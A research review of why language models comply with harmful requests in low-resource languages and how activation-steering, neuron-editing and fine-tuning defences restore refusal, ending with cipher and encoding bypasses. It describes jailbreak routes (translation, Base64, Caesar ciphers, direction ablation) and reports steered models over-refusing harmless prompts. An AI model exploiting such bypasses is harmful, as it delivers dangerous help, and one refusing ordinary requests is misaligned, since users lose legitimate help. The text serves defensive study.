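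A larger gap in the evidence is that both papers measure the effect of adding the refusal direction only on harmful requests, so the 1% compliance in Belarusian could come from a model that refuses everything. In English, adding a fixed refusal vector often makes a model refuse most harmless requests, and there is no obvious reason to expect otherwise in other languages. Faruna tested harmless requests on Llama-3-8B, using a method that raises every activation to at least a set level along an English refusal direction. The model refused many more harmful requests in Yoruba, Igbo and Igala, but also every harmless test prompt in those languages.

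## Why do models comply in low-resource languages, and can steering repair it?

A model that answers a harmful request in Swahili may not represent the request as harmful, or it may do so and still not refuse. If harmful and harmless Swahili requests produce nearly the same activations, a gate cannot separate them, and steering strongly enough to block the harmful ones will also block the harmless ones. If the activations differ, a defender can detect the harmful requests and steer the model towards refusing them.

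Wang and colleagues favour the explanation that models detect harm less reliably in these languages, because the activations for harmful and harmless prompts are closer together outside English. Aziz and colleagues argue that the models often detect the harm but don't refuse, and they built a steering defence on that idea.

### How far refusal falls

They extended PolyRefuse to 23 languages and grouped them by their share of Common Crawl, a public web archive that gives a rough idea of how much training text exists in each language. Ten languages have a share above 1% and count as high-resource. Seven fall between 0.1% and 1%. The six below 0.1% are Swahili, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala and Yoruba. The table gives refusal rates without steering.

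| Model | Harmful, high-resource | Harmful, medium-resource | Harmful, low-resource | Harmless, low-resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 85.6% | 74.4% | 28.8% | 13.5% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 94.5% | 92.5% | 70.3% | 10.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.5% | 69.8% | 32.5% | 5.9% |
| Average | 87.9% | 78.9% | 43.9% | 9.9% |

The models refuse about 1% of harmless requests in high-resource languages and 10% in low-resource ones, though Aziz and colleagues describe this rate as low throughout. The models also refuse fewer harmful requests in low-resource languages.

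The judge, GPT-4o-mini, was told to count garbled or irrelevant replies as non-refusals, and small models produce many of these in languages they handle poorly. A refusal rate of 43.9% therefore does not mean that the models gave useful harmful answers to the other 56% of prompts. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) reports an audit of 200 non-harmful Chinese and Hindi answers from models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, in which 40% were real refusals and 51.5% were language-related failures or deflections.

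### Order along one direction

To test whether the models detect harm, Aziz and colleagues computed the difference between mean activations on harmful and harmless prompts at the final token, pooled over the ten high-resource languages. They call this a harmfulness direction, though Arditi and colleagues compute their refusal direction in much the same way. Ablating it at a single middle layer cut refusal of harmful requests in high-resource languages to nearly zero on Qwen and below 15% on Gemma and Llama, so the direction does influence refusal.

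Each request then gets a harmfulness score, s = h · v, where h is its activation and v the direction. The measure of separation is AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen harmful request scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one:

AUC = (pairs in which the harmful request scores higher + half the ties) / all pairs

Random scores give an AUC of 0.5, and perfect ordering gives 1. Most of the 23 languages had an AUC above 0.85, and even the lowest were far above 0.5. Several languages had a high AUC but a low refusal rate.

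High AUCs are compatible with Wang and colleagues' low Silhouette scores because AUC depends only on the order of scores along one direction. The Silhouette score uses distances between whole activations, which also reflect differences in topic, length and wording. Suppose that activations in both groups vary independently in 50 dimensions, with a standard deviation of 1 in each, and that the group averages differ by 4 along one dimension. Two activations from the same group are then typically √(2 × 50) = 10 apart, and two from different groups √(100 + 16) ≈ 10.8 apart. The Silhouette score is about 0.8 / 10.8 = 0.07, which suggests almost complete overlap, yet the AUC along the dimension where the averages differ is above 0.99.

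*Minionese* (Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra, 2026) found a similar pattern in Swahili. It measured Silhouette scores and probe AUC in 18 languages on Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Aya-Expanse-8B. On all three models, Swahili's Silhouette scores were well below those of languages with comparable resources, but probes trained on Swahili still had an AUC of about 0.85 or higher.

Neither measure changes if every score in a language falls by the same amount, so a high AUC does not show that the scores are high enough to make the model refuse.

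### Scores in the right order but too low

The scores below are invented. Assume that the model refuses any request scoring above 5, a threshold that suits English.

| Language | Harmful scores | Harmless scores | AUC | Harmful requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 6, 7, 8, 9 | 0, 1, 2, 4 | 1.00 | 4 of 4 |
| Low-resource language | 1, 3, 4, 6 | −2, −1, 0, 2 | 0.94 | 1 of 4 |

In the low-resource language, the harmful request scores higher in 15 of the 16 harmful-harmless pairs, but only one harmful request scores above the refusal threshold. Adding 2.5 to every score raises the harmful ones to 3.5, 5.5, 6.5 and 8.5, so the model refuses three of the four. The highest harmless score rises to 4.5, which is still below the threshold. Lowering the threshold to 2.5 would have the same effect.

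Aziz and colleagues found a shift of this kind in all three models. The average harmful request scored lower in low-resource languages, although harmful and harmless requests remained separable. When they added increasing amounts of the direction to Qwen, refusal of harmful requests rose in every group of languages. The lower-resource groups needed more of the direction to reach their peak refusal rate, and some requests never produced a refusal. The experiment tested only harmful requests, so it doesn't show that a single fixed addition would avoid causing refusals of harmless ones.

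In *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, Kompella and Mahajan (2026) studied Sarvam-30B, a reasoning model built for English and Indian languages, and paired each harmful prompt with a similar harmless one. The harmfulness directions for English and five Indian languages were nearly parallel in the middle of the network, with cosine similarities of about 0.9. Adding the direction at every step of generation made the model refuse 65% of the harmful Indian-language prompts it had previously answered and only 4% of the harmless ones. Adding a random vector of the same length made it refuse about 13% of the harmful prompts.

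This fits the invented example well, since one push moved most harmful requests over the threshold and left nearly all harmless ones below it. But the sample was small (the 95% confidence interval for the 65% is 50% to 78%), and the developers built Sarvam for these languages. A model may recognise harm in Tamil because it was trained to work in Tamil, so this result is weak evidence about Llama in Yoruba.

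### How much of the separation is about harm?

PolyRefuse takes its harmful prompts from collections of attack requests and its harmless ones from Alpaca, so a direction could separate the two sets partly by style. A harder test uses harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones.

Balani and Panda (2026) ran this test in *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide* as a direct reply to Aziz and colleagues. They trained probes on English activations and applied them to nine other languages, once with AdvBench and Alpaca prompts and once with XSTest. They describe the 200 harmful XSTest prompts as "safe requests", apparently by mistake, since XSTest has 250 safe prompts and 200 unsafe ones. The table gives the probes' AUC on Qwen2.5-7B.

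| Language | Easy harmless prompts | Hard harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
| English | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| French | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Hindi | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| Telugu | 1.00 | 0.79 |
| Swahili | 0.99 | 0.79 |
| Amharic | 0.98 | 0.56 |

The results on Aya-Expanse-8B were similar. The Amharic probe barely beat chance when the harmless prompts looked like harmful ones, which suggests it was detecting something other than harm.

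Poor translation could produce the same pattern. Balani and Panda translated the prompts with a small open model and checked how much of the text survived translation back into English. Telugu and Vietnamese scored about equally well on this check, but the AUC fell by 0.21 in Telugu and 0.02 in Vietnamese, so general translation quality is an unlikely explanation. The check is less able to rule out errors in single words, which can decide whether an XSTest prompt is harmful but would hardly affect a score averaged over all the text. With only nine languages, the effect of resource level was no longer statistically significant after they controlled for each language's number of tokens per word.

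Ifebi and colleagues avoided the difference in style in another way, by replacing the harmful phrases in each harmful prompt to make a harmless one with the same sentence structure and length. With these pairs, the AUC remained high in most languages but approached chance for Yoruba and Zulu in the late layers. Aziz and colleagues measured scores in earlier layers, such as layer 10 of Llama's 32, which may explain part of the disagreement over Yoruba.

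The most negative results come from Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*. Native speakers corrected their prompts in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. For each language, they measured how much of the English gap between harmful and harmless prompts remained along the English direction:

retained share = (r_English · r_language) / (r_English · r_English)

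Here each r is a difference in means. If r_English is (4, 0) and r_language is (0.4, 3), the retained share is 1.6 / 16 = 10%. For Mistral, Llama and Qwen2.5, the retained share was below 10% in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and language, and often negative. The exception was Swahili on Llama, at 27%.

A retained share below zero means the average harmful prompt scored lower than the average harmless one, which is hard to reconcile with an AUC far above 0.5. Aziz and colleagues chose the most effective layer for each model, while Oppong and colleagues report layer 16 for all of them. But on Qwen, Aziz and colleagues used layer 15, only one layer away, so the discrepancy more likely comes from the different prompts than from the different layers.

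The studies give decent support to the idea that models recognise harm in medium-resource languages but fail to refuse. The evidence for this is weaker in Swahili. In Amharic and Yoruba, weak recognition probably contributes to the failures too. Aziz and colleagues have softened their claim. In the abstract of their first version, they wrote that the direction separated low-resource prompts "nearly as well as high-resource ones". In the later version, they say only that a complete absence of harmfulness information cannot explain many of the failures.

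### A gate calibrated with 32 examples per class

Their defence combines a classifier with two opposite interventions. Building the classifier starts with a separate harmfulness direction for each of the ten high-resource languages. A singular value decomposition of these ten vectors gives ten perpendicular axes, stored as the columns of a matrix B. Since there are ten vectors and ten axes, this step discards nothing and simply gives a tidy description of the space that the vectors span. For a new prompt, the classifier computes

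z = hᵀB

which reduces an activation of several thousand numbers to ten. Logistic regression then combines these, after standardising them, into one score:

g = w · z + c

The weights w and the constant c come from 200 harmful and 200 harmless prompts in each high-resource language. The calibrated version adds 32 harmful and 32 harmless prompts in the target language to the training data. The defender sets a threshold τ on g. Aziz and colleagues say in the text that they choose τ to maximise F1 on the target-language examples, but in their algorithm listing they choose it on the whole training set, where the 64 target-language examples would have little influence.

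The classifier runs once per prompt. If g is above τ, the defence adds the pooled high-resource direction at one layer, with strength λ, while the model generates its reply. Otherwise, it ablates the same direction at that layer.

The strength λ is the upper quartile of harmful scores in high-resource languages minus the lower quartile of harmless ones. If those quartiles were 8 and 1, λ would be 7, and a harmful Khmer request scoring 3 would move to 10. λ is deliberately large enough to bring weak scores into the range where the model refuses in English, and it doesn't need to be tuned for each language.

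CAST leaves a prompt alone when its gate is not triggered, whereas this defence removes the push towards refusal when its classifier judges a prompt harmless. This should reduce mistaken refusals of harmless requests. It also makes errors more serious, because a harmful request that the classifier misses loses whatever refusal signal it had.

### Results in six low-resource languages

Aziz and colleagues compared the gate with CAST, which steers only when a threshold is crossed, and AdaSteer, which fits the steering strength to each request. They tested each of these two methods with its original training data and with the gate's training data. The table shows averages over the three models and six languages, some of them computed from the published results for each language.

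| Method | Harmful refusal | Harmless refusal | Selectivity (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 43.9% | 9.9% | 34.0 |
| CAST, original data | 60.3% | 29.5% | 30.9 |
| CAST, matched data | 51.9% | 18.3% | 33.6 |
| AdaSteer, original data | 60.9% | 31.5% | 29.4 |
| AdaSteer, matched data | 59.6% | 52.8% | 6.8 |
| New gate, high-resource data only | 54.5% | 10.1% | 44.4 |
| New gate, with 32 target examples per class | 67.2% | 12.7% | 54.5 |

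Neither older method improved average selectivity, which was 34.0 points for the unsteered models. CAST with matched data scored 33.6, as it raised refusal of harmful requests by 8.0 points but refusal of harmless ones by 8.4. AdaSteer scored 6.8 after refitting to the new data. Refitting accounts for part of that low score, since the original version scored 29.4, but even the original did worse than no steering.

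With target-language examples, the new gate raised selectivity from 15 to 42 points on Qwen, from 60 to 80 on Gemma and from 27 to 42 on Llama. Without them, it still reached 39 on Qwen and 76 on Gemma, but on Llama selectivity fell to 19, below the unsteered model. Llama's refusal rate for harmful requests dropped from 33% to 24% on average and from 45% to 25% in Khmer. The ablation step probably explains this drop, since a threshold set on high-resource languages would classify many lower-scoring harmful requests as harmless, and ablation would then remove their remaining refusal signal.

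The next table gives the refusal rate for harmless requests before and after steering with the calibrated gate.

| Language | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili | 9.0% → 10.4% | 1.0% → 3.6% | 0.8% → 1.4% |
| Amharic | 5.4% → 10.4% | 14.4% → 16.4% | 7.0% → 8.4% |
| Burmese | 8.4% → 10.8% | 3.8% → 5.8% | 8.0% → 7.2% |
| Khmer | 7.0% → 15.6% | 5.4% → 8.2% | 5.2% → 4.8% |
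| Sinhala | 11.6% → 25.6% | 5.8% → 8.0% | 4.8% → 8.0% |
| Yoruba | 39.8% → 48.6% | 30.4% → 25.6% | 9.8% → 9.2% |

The increase averaged about three points but varied widely. On Qwen, the gate more than doubled mistaken refusals in Khmer and Sinhala, and the model refused nearly half of all harmless Yoruba requests. These harmless requests were plain everyday instructions. If the classifier relies partly on prompt style, as Balani and Panda's results suggest it might, harmless questions that sound dangerous would probably be refused more often.

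Aziz and colleagues report that the gate preserved general ability on Global-MMLU, a multilingual version of the MMLU exam questions. Average accuracy rose by 0.4 points on Qwen and 0.6 on Gemma and did not change on Llama. However, the benchmark covers only four of the six languages, and the unsteered models often scored close to chance. Guessing among the four options would score 25%, and the unsteered model scored below 29% in nine of the 12 combinations of model and language. A model that is close to guessing has little accuracy to lose, so these results are weak evidence that steering does no damage.

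For replies of 128 tokens, the gate added 0.7% to 2.2% to generation time, compared with 3% to 14% for CAST and 9% to 10% for AdaSteer.

Calibration also takes little work, and calibrating on one language is sometimes enough for several. On Gemma, a classifier calibrated on one low-resource language had an average F1 of 0.91 both on that language and on the others. On Llama, the average fell from 0.80 on the calibration language to 0.63 on the others, so a defender using Llama would need examples from each language and a way to identify the language of each request.

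### Which harmful requests still get through

Some harmful requests get through because the classifier misses them, and others get through even though the classifier catches them and the defence adds the direction. The table splits the calibrated gate's remaining failures into these two groups.

| Model | Harmful requests not refused | Classifier missed the harm | Steered but still not refused |
|---|---|---|---|
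| Qwen2.5-7B | 1,281 of 3,432 | 32% | 68% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 315 of 3,432 | 94% | 6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1,786 of 3,432 | 50% | 50% |

On Gemma, steering nearly always makes the model refuse once the classifier flags a request, so a better classifier would remove most of the failures. On Qwen, many failures would remain even with a perfect classifier. In Amharic, Qwen's classifier flagged 84% of harmful requests, but 52% of all harmful requests were flagged and still not refused. Stronger steering might help. But many of those replies may have been garbled Amharic, which the judge counts as non-refusal even though it would be useless to an attacker. Aziz and colleagues do not separate garbled replies from real compliance.

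Human labels for 600 replies agreed with the judge's on 92.5%. In 32 of the 45 disagreements, the judge labelled the reply a refusal and the human did not, so every method's true refusal rate is probably somewhat lower than reported.

IndoSafety is a benchmark of harmful requests in Indonesian and related languages that native speakers wrote or edited, and results on it suggest that the gate does not depend on Google Translate. With steering, refusal of harmful requests rose from 6% to 68% on Qwen, from 15% to 89% on Gemma and from 16% to 60% on Llama. The classifier missed only about 5% of harmful requests. Even after steering, though, Qwen failed to refuse 39% of the requests about specifically Indonesian subjects, and Llama failed to refuse 50%.

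Aziz and colleagues note that they studied only three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and that the gate does not replace multilingual safety training or guarantee coverage of every kind of harm. It is also not guaranteed to work against adversarial prompts. All their tests used direct requests, including harmful questions from the MultiJail benchmark without the jailbreak instruction that can accompany them.

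An attacker could easily combine translation with a jailbreak, and the classifier may well do worse on such prompts because it reads the activation at the final token and learns from plain requests. Doda (2026, *Before the Last Token*) found that English safety probes of this type detected most plain harmful prompts but missed many jailbreaks, because the evidence of harm was at earlier tokens. For this gate, a missed jailbreak would be worse than an ordinary miss, since the defence would then ablate the direction that might have made the model refuse.

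## What other activation defences work across languages?

Aziz and colleagues train their gate on labelled prompts in ten high-resource languages, and it works best with examples from the target language too. Other researchers try to use less of this data. Some use only an English direction, some use the activity of neurons that several languages share, and some change the model's weights instead of its activations. Nearly all report, for each language, how many harmful requests the defence stops, but few report how many harmless ones it blocks.

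### A minimum level along the English direction

Faruna designed Latent Space Refusal Anchoring for Yoruba, Igbo, Hausa and Igala, a language with over two million speakers in Nigeria. The method needs no text in any of them. It takes the difference in means between 100 harmful and 50 harmless English prompts, scales it to length one and sets a minimum level α along it at one layer:

h′ = h + max(0, α − h · v̂) v̂

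If α is 2, the clamp moves an activation at −1 along the direction up by 3 and leaves an activation at 5 unchanged. Unlike fixed addition, it does not shift activations that are already far enough towards refusal. But it moves every activation below α to exactly α, so if harmful and harmless requests both start below α, it removes any difference between them along the direction.

That may be why Llama-3-8B refused nearly every harmless prompt under the clamp in all six languages tested (the four above plus Swahili and Arabic). Qwen2.5-7B did better in some languages. The table gives its refusal rates at the strongest setting, measured on 50 harmless and about 100 harmful prompts per language.

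| Language | Harmful, before | Harmful, after | Harmless, after | Selectivity, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Igbo | 22% | 60% | 10% | 50 points |
| Igala | 2% | 51% | 6% | 45 points |
| Yoruba | 1% | 36% | 24% | 12 points |
| Hausa | 4% | 55% | 50% | 5 points |
| Swahili | 2% | 13% | 12% | 1 point |
| Arabic | 11% | 1% | 0% | 1 point |

Faruna's abstract reports that Qwen and Mistral-7B refused fewer than 8% of harmless prompts. On Qwen at this clamp strength, this holds only for Igala and Arabic. Selectivity in Hausa never rose above 14 points, even with a weaker clamp. On Mistral, the clamp raised refusal of harmful requests by 75 points in Igala, where 6% of harmless prompts were refused, and by 25 points in Yoruba, where 8% were.

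The largest gains are on Llama-3.1-70B, at 96 to 100 points in all four target languages, but Faruna did not measure how often that model refused harmless requests. Faruna infers that the model kept its abilities because, by Faruna's account, the KL divergence, which measures how much steering changes the model's output probabilities, was close to zero. But the reported values are between 2.6 and 3.5 nats, above the limit of 2.5 that Faruna set for an acceptable change.

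Faruna also read 128 replies by hand. On the 70B model, 92% of the apparent refusals in Yoruba and 84% in Igala were real. On the smaller models, most apparent refusals only expressed uncertainty about the language, so the figures in the table overstate how often Qwen really refused.

The evidence on general ability is limited. MMLU accuracy fell by 0.28 points on Llama-3-8B, 0.35 on Qwen and 0.98 on Mistral, although the abstract gives the drop as less than 0.35 throughout. The test had 572 questions, so the largest drop amounts to about six answers. The Mistral test also used a clamp level of 2, while the gains in refusal needed a level of 25.

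### One feature instead of the whole direction

To avoid the collapse on Llama-3-8B, Faruna replaced the difference in means with a single feature from a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents activations using a few features from a large set. The feature was strongly active on harmful English prompts and inactive on harmless ones. Steering with one well-chosen feature might increase refusal with fewer side effects than steering with the full direction. The table compares the changes in refusal of harmful requests.

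| Language | Refusal rate before | Full direction | Single feature | KL divergence, single feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Igbo | 30% | +80 points | +70 points | 2.35 nats |
| Igala | 16% | +81 points | +62 points | 1.35 nats |
| Hausa | 22% | +82 points | +53 points | 0.93 nats |
| Swahili | 46% | +62 points | +20 points | 0.44 nats |
| Yoruba | 14% | +81 points | +6 points | 0.25 nats |
| Arabic | 90% | +21 points | −48 points | 2.56 nats |

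Some of the full-direction gains are impossible given the starting rates. For example, an 80-point rise from 30% would put Igbo at 110%. The starting rates for the two variants may therefore come from different runs.

Faruna says that the single feature avoids the collapse, but infers this from a KL divergence below 1 nat on harmless prompts, without counting how many of them the model refused. The inference is partly right. If the model normally refuses 5% of harmless prompts, raising that to 100% would take a divergence of at least ln(1/0.05) = 3.0 nats, so a value below 1 does rule out total collapse. But 1 nat would still allow a refusal rate of about 55%, and the 2.35 nats for Igbo would allow about 90%. The feature may well be much safer than the full direction, but only a count of refusals on harmless prompts could establish that.

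Faruna attributes the small gain in Yoruba to a ceiling effect from its 14% starting rate. But a low starting rate leaves more room for improvement, and Igala gained 62 points after starting at 16%. The feature may have little influence on how this model answers in Yoruba.

### Why did Arabic fail?

According to Faruna, the English direction lowered refusal in Arabic on every model and at every strength, because Arabic refusals occupy a different region of activation space. This conflicts with the results of Wang and colleagues, who tested 14 languages and found that the English direction changed refusal in Arabic as it did in other languages in which the models already refuse.

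Faruna's figures do not fit the claim well. The 21-point rise in the last table contradicts "every strength". It is also impossible, because the result would exceed 100% whether the starting point was 90% or 80%, the lower end of the range Faruna gives in a conference abstract. The geometry does not distinguish Arabic either. Its drift from English was 0.90, compared with 0.95 for Yoruba and Swahili, and refusal rose in both of those languages on the same model.

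For Qwen2.5-7B, the more likely explanation is that the two studies measured refusals differently. Without steering, Faruna's model refused 11% of harmful Arabic requests, while Wang and colleagues' copy of the same model refused at least 83%. For Yoruba, the rates were 1% and 26%. Faruna does not describe the automatic test for refusals, and generated the replies with a repetition penalty of 2.5, which strongly discourages the model from reusing words. This can distort replies enough that a scorer misses real refusals. If the scorer missed most Arabic refusals before steering, its count after steering is unreliable too.

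That explanation does not work for Llama-3-8B, because its starting refusal rate of 80 to 90% suggests that the scorer recognised Arabic refusals. Clamping the single feature cut that rate by 48 points. The feature came from English prompts and may do something different in Arabic, or the clamp may have garbled the replies so that they no longer counted as refusals. Faruna's results do not distinguish between these two possibilities.

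The same clamp level may also disturb activations more in one language than in another. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026), which steers models along a direction for their assistant character, sets the strength for each language according to the average length of the activations in that language. Faruna used one set of levels for all six languages.

### Neurons that several languages share

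A direction spreads a small change over thousands of coordinates. Xie, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Kernel*, look for a small number of coordinates that matter for safety in every language. Their "neurons" are individual output values of the feed-forward parts of the model. For each neuron, let Δ be its average activation on unsafe prompts minus its average on safe ones, and ρ its typical variation within each set. Its score is

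score = z(Δ / ρ) + z(Δ)

where z rescales values so that they are comparable between different parts of the model. The first term favours neurons that separate the two sets reliably, and the second favours neurons that shift a lot.

The safety kernel is the set of neurons that rank among the 5,000 highest-scoring in each of six languages (English, Chinese, Italian, Korean, Thai and Bengali). It has roughly 1,000 neurons in Qwen3-8B and 1,400 in Llama-3.1-8B, or about 0.1% of those examined. Setting them to zero raised the average attack success rate from 16% to 69% on Qwen and from 27% to 72% on Llama. Setting an equal number of random neurons to zero changed it by less than three percentage points.

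Deleting neurons shows that they matter, but a defence has to use them to produce refusals. For this, Xie and colleagues record the average activation of the kernel neurons while the model writes refusals in English and in Chinese. They average the two sets of values to get a state s and add it at every token of a request in another language:

h′ = h + 4s, on the kernel neurons only

The table gives the average attack success rate on MultiJail, a set of 315 harmful requests in several languages, with GPT-4o as judge.

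| Model | Before | After | Share of successes removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 20.2% | 12.0% | 41% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 36.0% | 30.7% | 15% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 5.2% | 3.2% | 39% |

The effect goes in the same direction on all three models but is modest, especially on Llama, which had the most room to improve. One reason may be that s is the average activation during refusals, not the difference between refusals and ordinary replies, so adding it amplifies whatever these neurons normally do, including anything unrelated to refusal. The method also has no gate, so it adds s on harmless requests too. For this experiment, Xie and colleagues report neither refusals of harmless requests nor benchmark scores. Their figures on general ability come from a separate experiment in which they train the model.

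Liang, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Multilingual Safety Alignment Via Sparse Weight Editing*, tried a similar method using only English safety neurons, multiplying their activations by a factor greater than one. This reduced harmful replies in several languages, but by very different amounts. They attribute the variation to how many safety neurons each language shares with English. They measure overlap as the number of neurons in both sets divided by the number in either, so two sets of 100 that share 50 have an overlap of 50/150 = 0.33. High-resource languages overlapped more with each other than low-resource languages did with any other language.

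Xie and colleagues' results are consistent with this. The kernel grew by 4% when they left Italian out of the six languages and by 18% when they left out Bengali, so Bengali had kept more neurons shared by the other languages out of the kernel. A method that relies only on shared neurons would then be weakest in the languages that most need protection.

### What changing the weights adds

In their training experiment, Xie and colleagues use LoRA, a low-compute form of fine-tuning that adds a small trainable update to the model's weight matrices. They train on harmful prompts paired with refusals in several languages, and restrict the update to the kernel neurons. The table compares this with no training and with a normal LoRA update on the same data. MGSM is a multilingual set of school mathematics problems.

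| Model and training | Attack success rate | MMLU | MGSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, none | 16.4% | 72.6% | 56.0% |
| kernel neurons only | 7.5% | 72.4% | 58.0% |
| all neurons | 5.5% | 71.3% | 44.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, none | 26.5% | 67.8% | 47.0% |
| kernel neurons only | 5.3% | 67.0% | 46.1% |
| all neurons | 4.7% | 65.9% | 38.1% |

On Llama, training through the kernel neurons reduced successful attacks by 80%, whereas adding a fixed state s to the same neurons reduced them by 15%. The two averages cover different sets of languages, but the gap is too large for that to be the main reason. A trained update can respond differently to different inputs, while s is the same for every request. On five languages not used to find the kernel, training cut the attack success rate from 19% to 5% on Llama and from 14% to 9% on Qwen.

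Unrestricted training blocked slightly more attacks but lowered MGSM scores by 9 to 12 points. Updating only the kernel avoids most of that loss, so much of the damage from safety training seems to come from changes that safety does not need. Updating an English-only set of the same size did worse on Qwen, with an MGSM score of 45%, so keeping the update small is not enough by itself to preserve mathematical performance.

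Xie and colleagues also test SS-Neuron, an earlier fine-tuning method by a team that includes two of them. It pairs English with each other language and targets the safety neurons that the two share, even if the remaining languages don't share them. On Llama, SS-Neuron and their newer method are practically tied, at 4.4% each on MultiJail. The results for the other baselines call for some caution because SmoothLLM's entries are identical on two different benchmarks.

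Liang and colleagues change the weights without any training. They look for a change ΔW to the weights of the safety neurons that makes harmful requests in other languages activate them as English ones do. If X_low holds the activations for those requests, D the gap between their safety-neuron activity and the English pattern, and X_safe the activations for harmless requests, they minimise

‖X_low ΔW − D‖² + γ ‖X_safe ΔW‖² + λ ‖ΔW‖²

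The first term closes the gap, the second keeps the effect on harmless requests small, and the third keeps the change itself small. The method also restricts ΔW to a few independent directions to avoid overfitting. As in AlphaSteer, the solution comes from a formula, but here it becomes a permanent part of the model. The table gives the number of unsafe replies to 313 translated harmful requests. MPO is a training method meant to close the safety gap between English and other languages.

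| Language | Qwen2.5-7B, none | Edit | MPO | Llama-3.2-3B, none | Edit | MPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 16 | 3 | 6 | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| Japanese | 39 | 9 | 8 | 79 | 34 | 50 |
| Bengali | 98 | 60 | 25 | 110 | 65 | 91 |
| Hebrew | 48 | 24 | 17 | 39 | 46 | 36 |

Training worked much better than the edit for Bengali on Qwen, but worse on Llama. The edit made replies in Hebrew slightly less safe on both Llama models tested. Combining training with the edit usually worked best, and left 11 unsafe replies in Bengali on Qwen2.5-7B.

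The edit barely affected Qwen2.5-7B's scores on MGSM and a multilingual version of MMLU, and no model lost more than about 2.5 points. MPO raised the 7B model's MGSM score from 32% to 38% and lowered its MMLU score by 2 points, so safety training does not always lower mathematics scores. The edit depends heavily on its harmless data. When Liang and colleagues dropped one of the two harmless datasets that anchor the edit on Llama-3.2-1B, the attack success rate rose to 69%, compared with 28% for the unedited model, and the MGSM score fell from 18% to almost zero.

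Neither Xie and colleagues nor Liang and colleagues include refusals of harmless requests in their main results. Other work on training suggests that the effect on such refusals varies. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) reports that multilingual safety training reduced over-refusal in Chinese from 10.8% to 3.1% on a Llama model, but raised it from 11.3% to 17.0% on an OLMo model. *Who Bridges Safety?* (2026), which trains only the parts of a model that carry safety between languages, reports refusal rates on XSTest close to those of the model without this training.

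### A trained defence with an English target

*AnchorRep* (Wertheizer, Himelstein and colleagues, 2026) uses a refusal direction, but it changes the model's weights. It trains a LoRA update to stop adversarial prompts that attackers develop on one model and reuse on another. For harmful prompts, the training makes the relations between the model's activations less like those in a second, frozen model, and pushes the activations towards a refusal direction built from English refusals. Further loss terms keep replies to harmless prompts close to the original model's.

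The direction is English, so they tested whether the protection extends to Spanish and Chinese. They wrote 100 harmful prompts, translated them and classified all 1,200 replies by hand, counting a reply as a failure only if it contained usable harmful content. Each cell covers 100 prompts, so the numbers below are both counts and percentages.

| Model | English | Spanish | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
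| Llama-3-8B, undefended | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Llama-3-8B, defended | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| Mistral-7B, undefended | 5 | 12 | 5 |
| Mistral-7B, defended | 0 | 2 | 2 |

The drop of ten in Spanish on Mistral is unlikely to be chance, but the drop of three in Chinese could be. Llama had almost no failures to remove. Wertheizer and colleagues conclude that the English refusal direction generalises across languages. The test does not fully support this, because the training has several parts and the test cannot isolate the direction's contribution. Spanish and Chinese are also high-resource languages, in which English directions were already known to work.

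None of the defended models produced garbled replies in this test. The test included no harmless prompts, so it did not measure over-refusal in Spanish or Chinese. In English, the defence raised refusals on OR-Bench by up to 7.7 points across five models.

### Why the results do not give a ranking

These defences differ in what their developers measured as much as in how well they work.

| Defence | Harmful requests | Who or what judged the replies | Harmless refusals outside English |
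|---|---|---|---|
| Clamp (Faruna) | Translated set of about 100 per language | Automatic refusal test, with 128 replies checked by hand | Measured on three of four models |
| Kernel state transfer (Xie and colleagues) | MultiJail | GPT-4o | Not reported |
| Weight edit (Liang and colleagues) | Translated StrongREJECT | Qwen3Guard | Not in the main results |
| AnchorRep (Wertheizer and colleagues) | 100 prompts in three languages | People | Not tested |

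The choice of requests alone can change a result severalfold. Using the same judge and the same four languages, Xie and colleagues found that undefended Gemma-2-9B gave harmful answers to 3.4% of one set of requests and 10.2% of another. The type of judge also affects the result, because a garbled reply counts as a failure of the defence when the judge checks for refusal, but usually as a success when it checks for harm.

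## Do activation defences stop ciphers and encodings?

A defence that works in every language the model was trained on may still fail on an encoded request, because the encoding hides the words and the model has to recover them before it can identify the request. Base64 rewrites text using a set of 64 characters, and a Caesar cipher shifts every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. By contrast, a request in Yoruba doesn't need decoding, because its words appear in ordinary training text, even if rarely.

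Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, attributed such failures to mismatched generalisation, where a model's abilities extend to kinds of input that its safety training did not cover. Yuan, Jiao and colleagues (2024), in *GPT-4 Is Too Smart to Be Safe*, introduced CipherChat and showed that conversations in cipher could bypass a model's safety training.

### When could harm become visible?

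Gates in conditional steering usually test the activations once, before the model starts its reply. Whether this test can detect harm in an encoded request should depend on when the model decodes the text. The table sets out the possibilities, based on reasoning about how transformers process text, but experiments have tested only parts of it.

| When the model decodes the request | What a gate on the prompt could detect | What should follow |
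|---|---|---|
| While reading, in early layers | The harm, much as in plain text | The defence works about as well as in English |
| While reading, but only in late layers | The harm, if the gate reads a late layer | A gate at an early or middle layer misses it |
| Only while writing the reply | An unusual format, but not the harm | The defender has to keep testing during the reply |
| Never | An unusual format, but not the harm | A missed refusal does little damage, because the model cannot answer usefully |

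If the model decodes the request only while writing its reply, the decoded words become part of that reply, and later tokens can use them. The harm may then show up in the activations, but too late for a gate that has already run. Timing should matter less for a defence that steers every request, since it doesn't have to detect anything.

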